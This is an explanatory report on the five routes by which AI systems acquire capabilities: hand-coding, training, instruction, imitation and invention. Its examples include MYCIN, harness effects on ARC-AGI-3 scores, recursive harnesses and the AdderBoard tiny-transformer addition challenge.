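# How AI systems acquire capabilities: hand-coding, training, instruction, imitation and invention

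## What does it mean for an AI system to acquire a capability?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can gain a skill in five ways. A programmer can write the skill in code (hand-coding), or training on data can produce it. Someone can tell the system how to do the task (instruction). The system can also copy a demonstrator (imitation) or find a method by its own trials (invention). Computer scientists have classified learning machines in roughly this way for decades. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude draw on all five, often for the same skill, so tracing any one skill to its source takes some care. This matters because a skill's origin affects whether it carries over to new tasks and how much of it people can inspect.

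### Capability, knowledge and elicitation

A capability is something a system can reliably do under stated conditions, and a skill is a narrow capability. The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that prints random digits will sometimes print the right answer to a sum, but it can't do arithmetic. A system that has memorised the answers to an exam of a hundred sums will get full marks on that exam but fail on other sums, so a fair test of addition needs sums that the system has not met.

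Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, put this into a formula. Let $q$ be a question from some range of questions, $p$ a prompt (the wording around the question), and $m$ the score that model $M$ earns. The capability is present if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau,$$

where the average score on the left must stay significantly above a baseline $\tau$ and must survive small rewordings. The rewording clause matters more than it may seem to. A model that answers "What is 23 + 34?" and fails on "Add 23 and 34" has picked up something, but it is hard to call that something addition.

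A capability measured as an average allows for some mistakes. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) treats this as a difference between machine learning and ordinary software. Because models are inferred from observations, engineers expect occasional errors and measure how often they occur, whereas a conventional programmer would call a single wrong output a bug. A model therefore has a capability to a degree. Any claim about a capability also includes the conditions. A model that cannot multiply two twenty-digit numbers unaided may do it every time with a calculator, in which case the model and calculator have the capability together.

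Stored knowledge is also different from capability. A model may recite the schoolbook rule for carrying digits and still get long sums wrong. Conversely, a model may be able to produce something that never appears in ordinary use. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined whether three language models bring non-causal content, such as supernatural events, into stories and problem solving. When asked outright for such content, the models produced it in 80 to 87% of cases. These counts were descriptive and had no pre-registered protocol, so they are better evidence that the ability exists than of how strong it is.

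Getting a system to show a capability it already has is called elicitation. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different ways of prompting, steering or further training a model expose different fractions of its latent behaviour. Steering means altering the network's internal activity while it runs. Balasubramanian and colleagues used steering to distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training.

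The researchers ran Qwen1.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and recorded how its internal activity differed. They fitted a linear map on a small set of unlabelled questions and used it to translate that difference into the internal coordinates of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. They then added the translated vector at each layer while the smaller model answered. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without any training. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the same small model reached 18.2% with a step-by-step prompt.

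The vector may have carried over some ability from the larger model. Another experiment makes this less likely, though it does not rule it out. A vector from a 4-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 61.1% to 71.3% on the mathematics questions of AGIEval, another test set, while the large model's own post-trained version scored 67.8%. The large model probably already had much of the mathematical skill.

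Further training muddies the line, since it can either surface a latent capability or teach a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that both cases can start from the same score and that both can show improvement with more data. They propose to count the information that training puts into the model. If a model gives the correct answer $y$ a probability of $P$, then encoding that answer with the model's help costs $-\log_2 P$ bits, so a surprising answer is expensive. Add up these costs over $n$ training examples, each time using the model as it stood just before it trained on that example. Then subtract what $n$ fresh examples would cost the finished model:

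$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one answer, $x_i$ is the question, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before example $i$, $\theta^*$ is the finished model, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average loss on new examples. The remainder, called the excess description length, is the predictive information that the model learned.

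Suppose two models start by guessing at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, which gives a loss of one bit per question. Model A learns the task after ten examples and then makes no errors, so it has absorbed about 10 bits. Model B improves evenly across all 1,000 questions and absorbs about 500. Both end up perfect, but it seems that A needed only a hint while B had to be taught. If the answers were coin flips, a model's total loss would be 1,000 bits in training and 1,000 bits on an equal number of new questions, so the measure would correctly be zero.

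A small figure is only a hint that the capability was already latent, because a very simple rule is also quick to teach. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model improves early in training when it picks up the expected answer format, which has little to do with the capability. Their paper works with theory and toy models. The distinction still matters in practice, because people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent capability, while teaching an absent one takes more of both, in more predictable amounts.

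### Where a skill sits, and how developers build a language model

An AI system can hold a skill in program code, in weights or in context. Code is a list of explicit steps that a person can read. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that determine how the network behaves. A large model has billions of them, and no single number corresponds to a skill like addition. Context is the text that a model receives at the time of use, including the question and any instructions or documents. It shapes the answer without changing the weights, and its effect lasts only while the text is present.

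Developers build today's language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. Many developers then add mid-training on smaller, selected data, which Balasubramanian and colleagues describe as reasoning and question-answering material. Fine-tuning continues training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts, and those that earn reward become more likely in future. The reward often comes from a verifier, a program or rule that automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded. Researchers use "base model" to mean the model as it was before the stage they are discussing.

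After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model runs inside a harness, the hand-written program that supplies tools, memory and a loop that calls the model repeatedly. For example, a coding assistant's harness opens files, runs the code the model writes and adds any error messages to the model's context. Two products with identical weights can therefore differ in what they can do, so a claim such as "this model can repair software bugs" is incomplete if it leaves out the harness.

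### The five routes

Two questions separate the routes: who supplies the content of the skill, and where does the skill sit?

| Route | Who supplies the content | Where the skill usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding | A programmer, who writes out the whole procedure | Program code |
| Training on data | The sources of the data; the training process finds the pattern | Weights |
| Instruction | Someone who describes the method | Context |
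| Imitation | A demonstrator, whose steps the system copies | Weights, or context if the demonstrations are in the prompt |
| Invention | The system's own trials; people supply a goal and a check | Weights, sometimes code or notes that the system saves |

An AI system could acquire the ability to add two forty-digit numbers in five ways. A programmer can hand-code it in a few lines that work through the digits from the right and carry where necessary. In training on data, developers give a network many sums with their answers and adjust its weights until it predicts the answers correctly. Researchers have done this with small networks without ever stating the carrying rule. In instruction, a user writes the rule into the prompt and the model applies it. In imitation, developers collect worked sums with every carry written out, and the network learns to produce the same steps. Invention requires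 only the problems and a verifier that checks the final answer. The network makes attempts, training makes the successful ones more likely, and the resulting method may differ from the one taught in schools.

Training on data and imitation are the most similar of these methods, because in both, the system learns from examples. Training on bare answers leaves the network to find some way of reaching them, whereas the demonstrations used in imitation show it a way.

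### Earlier divisions

Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), suggested that programmers write a child's mind and educate it, instead of trying to write an adult's. His child machine combined a hand-coded starting state with a teacher's rewards and punishments. He added a channel for orders in a symbolic language because he thought reward alone would be too slow. John McCarthy made instruction central to his Advice Taker, a program he proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). People would improve it by telling it about its situation and what they wanted, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. People now use language models in much the same way, although McCarthy had formal logic in mind.

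The question of where a system stores a skill also has a precedent. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), an encyclopedia article, defined a learning system as one that uses information from one interaction with its environment to do better in later ones. It grouped these systems by what they alter. Databases alter assertions, adaptive controllers alter parameters, and concept-forming programs alter structures. People now call the parameters weights, and the article's examples include the perceptrons of the early 1960s, forerunners of today's neural networks.

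Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell (1983), in *Machine Learning*, organised the field mainly by learning strategy, at a time when encoding knowledge by hand had become a bottleneck for AI. They ordered the strategies by how much the learner must infer for itself. The scale starts with a programmer implanting the knowledge, which leaves the learner nothing to infer, and continues through instruction, analogy and learning from examples to observation and discovery. A textbook chapter, *Learning*, has a similar list of five: built-in abilities, information that someone supplies, outside evaluation, experience, and analogy. It groups showing and telling together as supplied information. For language models it is better to separate them, because the learner has to do different things with a written rule and a worked example. Analogy has no row in the table above because it concerns reusing a skill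 on unlike tasks, which can happen however the skill was acquired.

In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Thomas Dietterich asked whether a program that improves has learned anything new or has only become faster. He built on Allen Newell's idea of describing a program by what it knows, regardless of how it works. Under Dietterich's test, a program knows whatever it would act on if it had unlimited computing time. It has learned at the knowledge level if that body of knowledge changes, but not if it only gets faster.

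Dietterich tried the test on three systems. The first judged whether it was safe to stack one object on another, starting from a correct but slow theory. From examples it derived a shortcut: object x may go on object y if x's volume times density is less than y's. This made it much faster but gave it no new knowledge. The second, the logic language Prolog, was given that all men are mortal, but could not work out whether Homer was mortal until someone added that Homer was a man. It had gained new knowledge, and anyone could have predicted the result. The third, ID3, is a program that learns rules from examples. After a single example, a small red square labelled "pretty", it classed every object as pretty. After a large black square labelled "ugly", it classed all black things as ugly. Size would have separated the two examples just as well, so the choice of colour was arbitrary. Dietterich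 concluded that ID3's knowledge was not enough to predict what it would learn next. One had to look at how the program worked, in particular its preference for the smallest decision tree. The same holds for training on data generally, since the examples alone never determine which rule a network will learn.

Oddly, Dietterich's knowledge test can count invention as a gain in speed. A chess program that improves only by playing against itself receives nothing from outside beyond the rules it began with. Given unlimited time, it could have worked out perfect play from those rules before any training, so the test counts all its progress as speed. But under a time limit, the trained program wins games that the untrained one loses. If a capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, and the time limit is one of those conditions, then getting faster can be a new capability.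 The knowledge test is therefore a useful supplement to this definition but would be a poor replacement for it.

### Three border cases

A single skill can combine several of the five routes, because the two questions apply to each part of the skill separately. Long before language models, researchers had developed so many learning methods that Michalski's *Inferential Theory of Learning as a Conceptual Basis for Multistrategy Learning* (1993) called for a common framework to relate them and combine them in single systems.

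Pretraining is the hardest case to classify. In this report it counts as training on data, with imitation as an ingredient where the corpus contains worked solutions and the model learns to produce them. A model that learns to predict the next word is, formally, copying the people who wrote the corpus, but calling all of pretraining imitation would make the term too broad to be useful. Most of the corpus doesn't demonstrate any particular skill, and much of what the model learns, such as which facts go together, is a pattern across millions of authors that none of them set out to produce.

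A skill file is a stored package of written instructions that a model reads when a task calls for it, and some skill files include scripts. For example, a skill file might contain directions on when to add long numbers exactly, along with a short program for doing so. The directions are instruction, and the script is hand-coding if a person wrote it. The model also needs weights that already let it follow written directions and run a program. The file as a whole belongs under instruction, with a hand-coded part. Deleting the script and testing again shows how much that part contributes. If the sums now come out wrong, the code was doing the addition, and the directions supplied only the knowledge of when to use it. If the model had written the script itself after a series of trials, the script's content would be an invention stored as code.

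The last case is a model that trains on its own successful attempts. Developers have the model try each problem many times, use a verifier to discard the failures, and fine-tune the model on what remains. The training step is identical to imitation, except that the examples come from the model's own attempts instead of an outside demonstrator. If we classify methods by who supplies the content, this is invention. But the model can train only on solutions it has already found at least once, so calling this invention doesn't settle the dispute over whether such training creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

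## What can programmers build in by hand?

Hand-coding works best where a person can state the whole procedure, as with long addition. Medical diagnosis is harder to hand-code, because doctors reason from partial evidence and often can't put their reasoning into words. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to capture this kind of judgement in expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules taken from specialists. They called this work knowledge engineering, a term that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum.

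### How a rule-based expert system works

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* works through a rule for identifying bacteria. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in oxygen), it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The expert who supplied the rule gave it a strength of 0.8.

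That strength is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (disproved) and 1 (proved). Facts about the patient have certainty factors too. Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the shape fairly clear (0.8) and the response to oxygen less so (0.6). MYCIN then does the following:

1. It checks the conditions in order and drops the rule if any of them has a certainty of 0.2 or less.
2. All three pass, so it takes the lowest value, 0.6, as its certainty that the whole "if" part holds.
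3. It multiplies 0.6 by the rule's own 0.8 and records the conclusion with a certainty of 0.48.

Often several rules support the same conclusion. If two of them give it positive certainties $X$ and $Y$, MYCIN combines them as

$$X + Y(1 - X).$$

If one rule gives 0.7 and another gives 0.4, the combined result is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The new evidence closes 40% of the gap between 0.7 and certainty. The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 is also 0.82.

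MYCIN chooses which rules to try by working backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it must determine whether the patient has an organism that needs treatment. A rule for deciding that depends on whether the organism is causing significant disease, and another rule treats this as likely if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule infers where a sample came from, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for this information. The doctor can type WHY to see the chain of rules that led to the question.

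MYCIN gave good advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists. The best faculty specialist scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the study is better evidence that the program matched specialists than that it beat them. The study used written case summaries, so it didn't test how MYCIN would do on a ward.

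The exact certainty factors seem to have mattered less than the rules themselves. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a 1979 experiment in which two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, rounded the certainty factors of MYCIN's rules to 0, 0.5 or 1. The list of suspected organisms changed in nine of ten cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three, partly because a single drug often works against many organisms.

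### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Programmers can type in a rule quickly, but getting it out of an expert is slow, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. People can't put much of what they know into words. Most English speakers can hear that "a big red ball" is right and "a red big ball" is wrong, but few could state the rule.

Even a good rule leaves out some of what the expert knows. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a Stanford report on MYCIN, points out that a rule linking a symptom to a diagnosis compresses an underlying model of the disease. The expert can fall back on that model when a case is unusual, but the program has only the link. Experts also disagree. In a 1976 e-mail reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, project member Jan Aikins passed on a Stanford professor's warning that East Coast specialists would probably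 not accept Stanford's certainty factors.

Rules also interact through the formula for combining evidence, even though part of their appeal was that an author could add one without touching the rest. Suppose an expert would put a diagnosis at 0.5 if a patient had any of three symptoms, however many were present. MYCIN's format encouraged authors to write this as three separate rules, which together give a patient with all three symptoms 0.875 instead of 0.5. Weak evidence can also add up to a high score, as when ten rules that each contribute 0.2 combine to give 0.89.

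Clancey complained in 1976 that some of MYCIN's new meningitis rules were so weak that they made sense only in combination. Victor Yu, who had written them, replied that the rules described independent pieces of evidence. Contrary evidence also caused trouble. Under the original formula, eight or nine supporting rules could raise a hypothesis to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold of 0.2, and MYCIN would treat the hypothesis as unsupported. The team changed the formula in about 1977, after which the same evidence gave 0.99.

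Larger rule bases take more work to maintain. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed a program called XCON for the Digital Equipment Corporation to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. XCON was a commercial success, and it grew from several hundred rules around 1980 to more than 6,000 later in the decade. Digital kept changing its products, so staff had to revise roughly half the rules every year.

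A hand-coded system also covers only what its programmers put into it. MYCIN had no rules about heart attacks, so if a patient was having a heart attack, it would have kept looking for an infection. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply the common sense that such programs lacked, for example that a person can't be in two places at once. Over more than three decades, Cyc grew to over 20 million rules and facts. It had some commercial and government users, but it never contained enough to learn most of the rest by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

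### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from this kind of history. The argument of Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, has roughly four premises:

- Computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers will have far more of it within a few years.
- Building in human knowledge helps in the short term, but the benefit levels off.
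- Search (trying many possibilities) and learning keep improving as computing power grows.
- Work on built-in knowledge takes time away from search and learning, and it tends to complicate programs in ways that make those methods harder to use.

Sutton argues that search and learning will outperform hand-built knowledge in the long run. His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for instance, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation beat them.

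This evidence is strong for fields like these four, which have a clear measure of success and either plenty of data or trials that are easy to run. It is weaker for a field like meningitis treatment in the 1970s, where there were few recorded cases and more computing power would not have produced more. The argument is also about research strategy over decades, so a programmer who needs correct sums tomorrow is still better off writing the addition by hand.

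The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had only moved elsewhere. His main example is the convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image. This lets the network recognise a cat in the top corner after training on cats in the middle. Researchers built that property in, and Brooks estimated that learning it from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the training images, write the labels and decide how training proceeds. Likewise, before a program can teach itself Go, a programmer has to write the rules and the condition for winning.

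Sutton could accept much of this, since he acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution and wants researchers to build in methods of discovery. The remaining dispute is about how specific the built-in part should be. Convolution is useful for almost any image, while MYCIN's rule about gram-negative rods covers only one family of bacteria. General design of the kind Brooks describes has lasted much better than specific content.

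Brooks also objected that training was becoming too expensive and that progress in computer chips was slowing. Developers have so far kept training much larger networks despite the cost, although most universities can't afford the largest training runs.

### Chess as a test

Programmers can hand-code two separate parts of a chess program, a search that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation that scores the positions where the search stops. A simple hand-written evaluation counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then subtracts points if the king is exposed.

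IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined more than 100 million positions a second, and its evaluation had about 8,000 features, whose weights its engineers set largely by hand with advice from grandmasters. The search relied on that evaluation to tell good positions from bad, so the match was a victory for hand-coded knowledge as well as for search, though Sutton presents it as a victory for search over human knowledge of chess.

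Stockfish, a free program that is among the strongest in the world, provides a cleaner test because its developers changed the evaluation and kept the search. In 2020 they added a small neural network that had learned to score positions, and by early 2024 they had removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. The search is still code that people write and tune. The early networks learned from scores that Stockfish had produced with its hand-written evaluation.

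The result supports Sutton on chess knowledge and Brooks on structure. But chess is a favourable case for learning because its rules are exact and a computer can generate as many games as it needs.

### Hand-written programs around trained models

With language models, much of the hand-coding now goes into harnesses and tools such as calculators. Programmers can also set the weights of a tiny network by hand, but nobody knows how to do this for a large language model.

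In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing what surrounds a model. They compare this to a shopping list, which replaces the task of remembering what to buy with the easier task of reading a list. In their example, a model that has to add a feature to a large software project can read the project's conventions in stored notes, so it doesn't have to keep track of them.

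ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize, has a harness simple enough to follow step by step. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness worked like this in July 2026:

1. The game sends the current screen as text, along with the level number.
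2. The harness adds this to a record of earlier moves and the model's brief notes, and gives the whole record to the model as context.
3. The model reasons in private, then returns a move and perhaps a note.
4. The harness passes the move to the game, which sends back a new screen.
5. The harness saves the move and the note but discards the private reasoning. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, it deletes the oldest messages.
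6. The loop starts again.

None of this code contains knowledge about a particular game, but step 5 has a large effect. Because the harness threw away the reasoning, the model had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI wrote a version that kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction (summarising a conversation when it grows too long). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own model with its own settings, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect.

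### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, on games that it does not publish. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives models from every developer the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare the two harnesses at the same setting:

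| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each row uses the same model, so the gap within it comes from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the bottom row, where Astra with its reasoning setting at "none" scores 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scores at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

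But the headline goes too far, because the Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and only preserves work the model has already done. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help in OpenAI's test and reached 38.3%, although that test used the public games. Astra must therefore have supplied most of the skill, which it could not fully use with the Standard harness. The adapter looks more like a way to elicit an existing capability than a new capability that programmers wrote in.

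The Standard harness is better for comparing models. On it, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. TNW points out that many reports instead compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter, which mixes the two harnesses. The Provider Adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do with the features that OpenAI designed for it. In that harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, so it was not simply trying moves until something worked.

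Neither score shows that Astra can handle open-ended work, because the games behave predictably and have fixed goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. In a separate test with a different harness, where the model could run code, it wrote its own maze solver and other game-specific tools, so a person doesn't have to write every program around a model.

### Training a model to use its harness

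A harness can also control how much of a task the model sees at once. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) investigates whether this helps with compositional generalization, the ability to solve a new problem by combining familiar parts. Many harnesses add every step to one growing context, so late in a long task the model faces a text unlike anything in its training.

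The Recursive Language Model harness keeps long material outside the main model's context. The main model writes code that cuts the material into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model and combines the answers. Each call gets a short, familiar task, even if the full task is new. For example, to count the spam in thousands of messages, the code might have each call label a small batch and then add up the results.

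The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, performance on the long versions rose closely with performance on the short ones. The model without a harness often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. A simpler harness that could run code but not make further model calls also did well on tasks that a program could solve entirely, but did poorly when each piece needed reading and judgement. Some strategies also carried over to new subjects. For example, training the system to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar mathematics problems.

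The results were more mixed on eight harder benchmarks. Before any training, the recursive harness lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's average score from 22.6 to 15.3 but raised that of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 30.5 to 46.1. Reinforcement learning on the short tasks then added 7 points for the weaker model and 2.4 for the stronger one, so their training carried over only partly.

Zhang and colleagues got a larger gain by fine-tuning the stronger model on about 9,500 example runs from easier, artificial tasks. Its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, which is the 26.9% relative increase the paper headlines, and it needed 6.5 turns per task, down from 18.4. But the artificial tasks were not independent of the test, because another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, had designed them after seeing separate samples from the same benchmarks, along with earlier attempts at them. The gain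 therefore shows that the model could apply a prepared strategy to new material, which is easier than finding a strategy for an unfamiliar kind of task.

In a final experiment, the fine-tuned model had to solve four tasks in a row, with each correct answer unlocking the next. It completed the chain in 55.2% of trials. The harness allowed it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, but a hint to do so lowered the success rate to 47.2%. After training on examples of this handover, the model completed 77.5% of the chains.

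## How does training on data put a skill into a network?

A neural network relies on weights instead of the written steps of a hand-coded program, and usually nobody sets those weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and improves them through a long series of small corrections. Developers choose the data, the shape of the network and the measure of success, but not the method the network ends up using. Researchers have to study the finished network to find out what that method is.

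### One training step

A training program needs a number for how wrong the network is, which researchers call the loss. For a language model, the loss is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. (A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit.) The program then computes the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Finally, it moves every weight a little way downhill:

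$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. As an example, suppose a toy model has a single weight $w$. Its input is "7 + 5 = 1", and the next token can only be "2" or "3". The model gives "2" a probability of $P = 1/(1+e^{-w})$.

1. At $w = 0$, $P$ is 0.5, so the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$.
2. The slope of the loss is $P - 1 = -0.5$. The minus sign means that raising $w$ lowers the loss.
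3. With $\eta = 1$, the new weight is 0.5.
4. $P$ is now 0.622, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

A second step takes $P$ to 0.706 and the loss to 0.348.

The toy model has only memorised one answer. A real network uses the same weights for every input, so a change that helps with one sum also alters its answers to others. Over many examples, changes that help with many sums add up, while changes that help with only one tend to be outweighed. A general method can develop this way, but it isn't guaranteed to.

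### Why predicting text teaches skills

Pretraining applies this step to ordinary text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each point is the token that comes next. Predicting that token well often takes a skill. For example, a receipt that lists two coffees at 3.40 each continues with 6.80, and a model that can multiply will have a lower loss at that point than one that can't.

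In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether prediction can produce this kind of hidden skill. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could work out from the network's internal activity which squares each player held. When they changed that activity as if a disc had been flipped, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The model had apparently learned to track the position because the position determines which moves can come next.

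Learning any one skill may lower a model's average loss only slightly, though. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer digit of a sum. Guessing among ten digits gives an average loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ on those tokens, so going from guessing to perfect arithmetic lowers the model's overall average loss by only 0.00023. A model can get part of that reduction more easily by memorising common sums. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that some early models did far better on arithmetic with numbers that were common in their training text. In some tests, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common numbers than for the least common. Those models were small by today's standards, but the result shows why a good score on familiar sums is weak evidence that a model has learned a general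 method.

### AdderBoard

Long addition is simple enough that researchers can follow the whole process. In early 2026, the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same prompt, which asked them to train the smallest transformer that could add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. Its defining part is attention, which lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a transformer with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the challenge to everyone as AdderBoard.

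An entry must use attention and write its answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back in as input for the next. The code around the network has to be generic. It can't pair up digits or keep track of carries, because then the code would be doing the addition. Entrants may choose how to format the numbers, for example by reversing the digits. The test has 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases. AdderBoard ranks networks with trained weights and networks with hand-set weights separately.

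Papailiopoulos divides the task into aligning the digits of the two numbers, adding each pair, and carrying. A tiny hand-set network from October 2026 shows how few weights this can take. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that an AI agent designed it in eight minutes for about a dollar. It has five parameters and works as follows:

1. **Aligning.** The input lists each number's ten digits from the ones upwards, followed by a zero, so matching digits are 11 places apart. The network marks positions with a wave that repeats every 11 places, which lets attention find the matching pair.
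2. **Adding.** One attention head (a unit that gathers information from chosen positions) averages the two current digits. The average is half the sum, which is enough to work from.
3. **Carrying.** A second head looks at the previous pair, whose digits add up to $s$, and at the digit $o$ that the network wrote for it. If that column produced a carry, $s - o$ is 9 or 10. Otherwise it is 0 or −1.

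To add 58 and 67, the network adds 8 and 7 to get 15 and writes 5. The difference, 15 − 5 = 10, means there is a carry, so the next column is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 and it writes 2. The two digits in that column add up to 11, and 11 − 2 = 9 also means there is a carry, so it writes 1. The network wrote the ones digit first, so the answer is 125.

The records have fallen quickly:

| | Trained weights | Hand-set weights |
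|---|---|---|
| First entries | 6,080 and 1,644 parameters | None |
| AdderBoard in April 2026 | 62 | 10 |
| Lowest figure outside that copy | 57, reported by Zarechnev in March 2026 | 5, reported by Ganesan in October 2026 |

Zarechnev (2026) presents the 57-parameter network in *MicroAdder*, although the April copy of the board lists only his 67-parameter version. Zarechnev, who posts the code as evindor, calls the write-up a weekend project, not a real scientific paper. He reports that the network got all 10,010 test sums right. Ganesan's network did the same on three separate sets of sums, and he has submitted it to the board.

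### What a network can represent and what training can find

A network with hand-set weights proves that a transformer of its size can represent addition, but not that training would find those weights. In February 2026, Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* estimated that about ten parameters should be enough in theory, but the network he managed to train had 181. Training was difficult partly because his design needed three weights in the ratio 1:10:100, which is hard to learn, and because some units can get stuck at zero and stop learning.

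Networks probably cannot learn some hand-set methods through training. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, one entrant describes a 36-parameter network that adds without carrying. It weights the digits by powers of ten, adds them into one large number and reads off the answer's digits. This needs more numerical precision than developers normally use in training, and the network's internal values are so large that training would almost certainly become unstable. The entrant therefore doubts that a transformer could learn the method.

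Software can also write a network's weights. *ALTA* (2024) describes a compiler that turns a short program for addition into a transformer with six attention heads and two more layers than the longer number has digits, so adding two 10-digit numbers would need 12 layers. *Can You Train a Computer?* raises the same problem on a larger scale. People can set a transformer's weights so that it works as a general-purpose computer, but it is much less clear that training could produce those weights.

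Zarechnev estimated that training needed 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-setting, based on hand-set networks with 36 to 40 parameters. With Ganesan's five parameters as the baseline, the ratio would be more than 11. Neither ratio is very meaningful, because the totals depend heavily on the counting rules. The 36-parameter network has 95 parameters if every non-zero entry counts. Under AdderBoard's rules, a repeated value counts once and fixed patterns that mark positions don't count. A separate contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts parameters that stay frozen during training. Zarechnev's total of 57 leaves out ten of those.

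*TinyAdder* presents a nine-parameter network and acknowledges pushing the rules. Ganesan's agents went further, claiming a one-parameter network after moving four of its weights into the program as constants. A stricter count put the total back at five. Ganesan gives the previous record for a network with hand-set weights as a disputed six parameters, or ten under strict counting.

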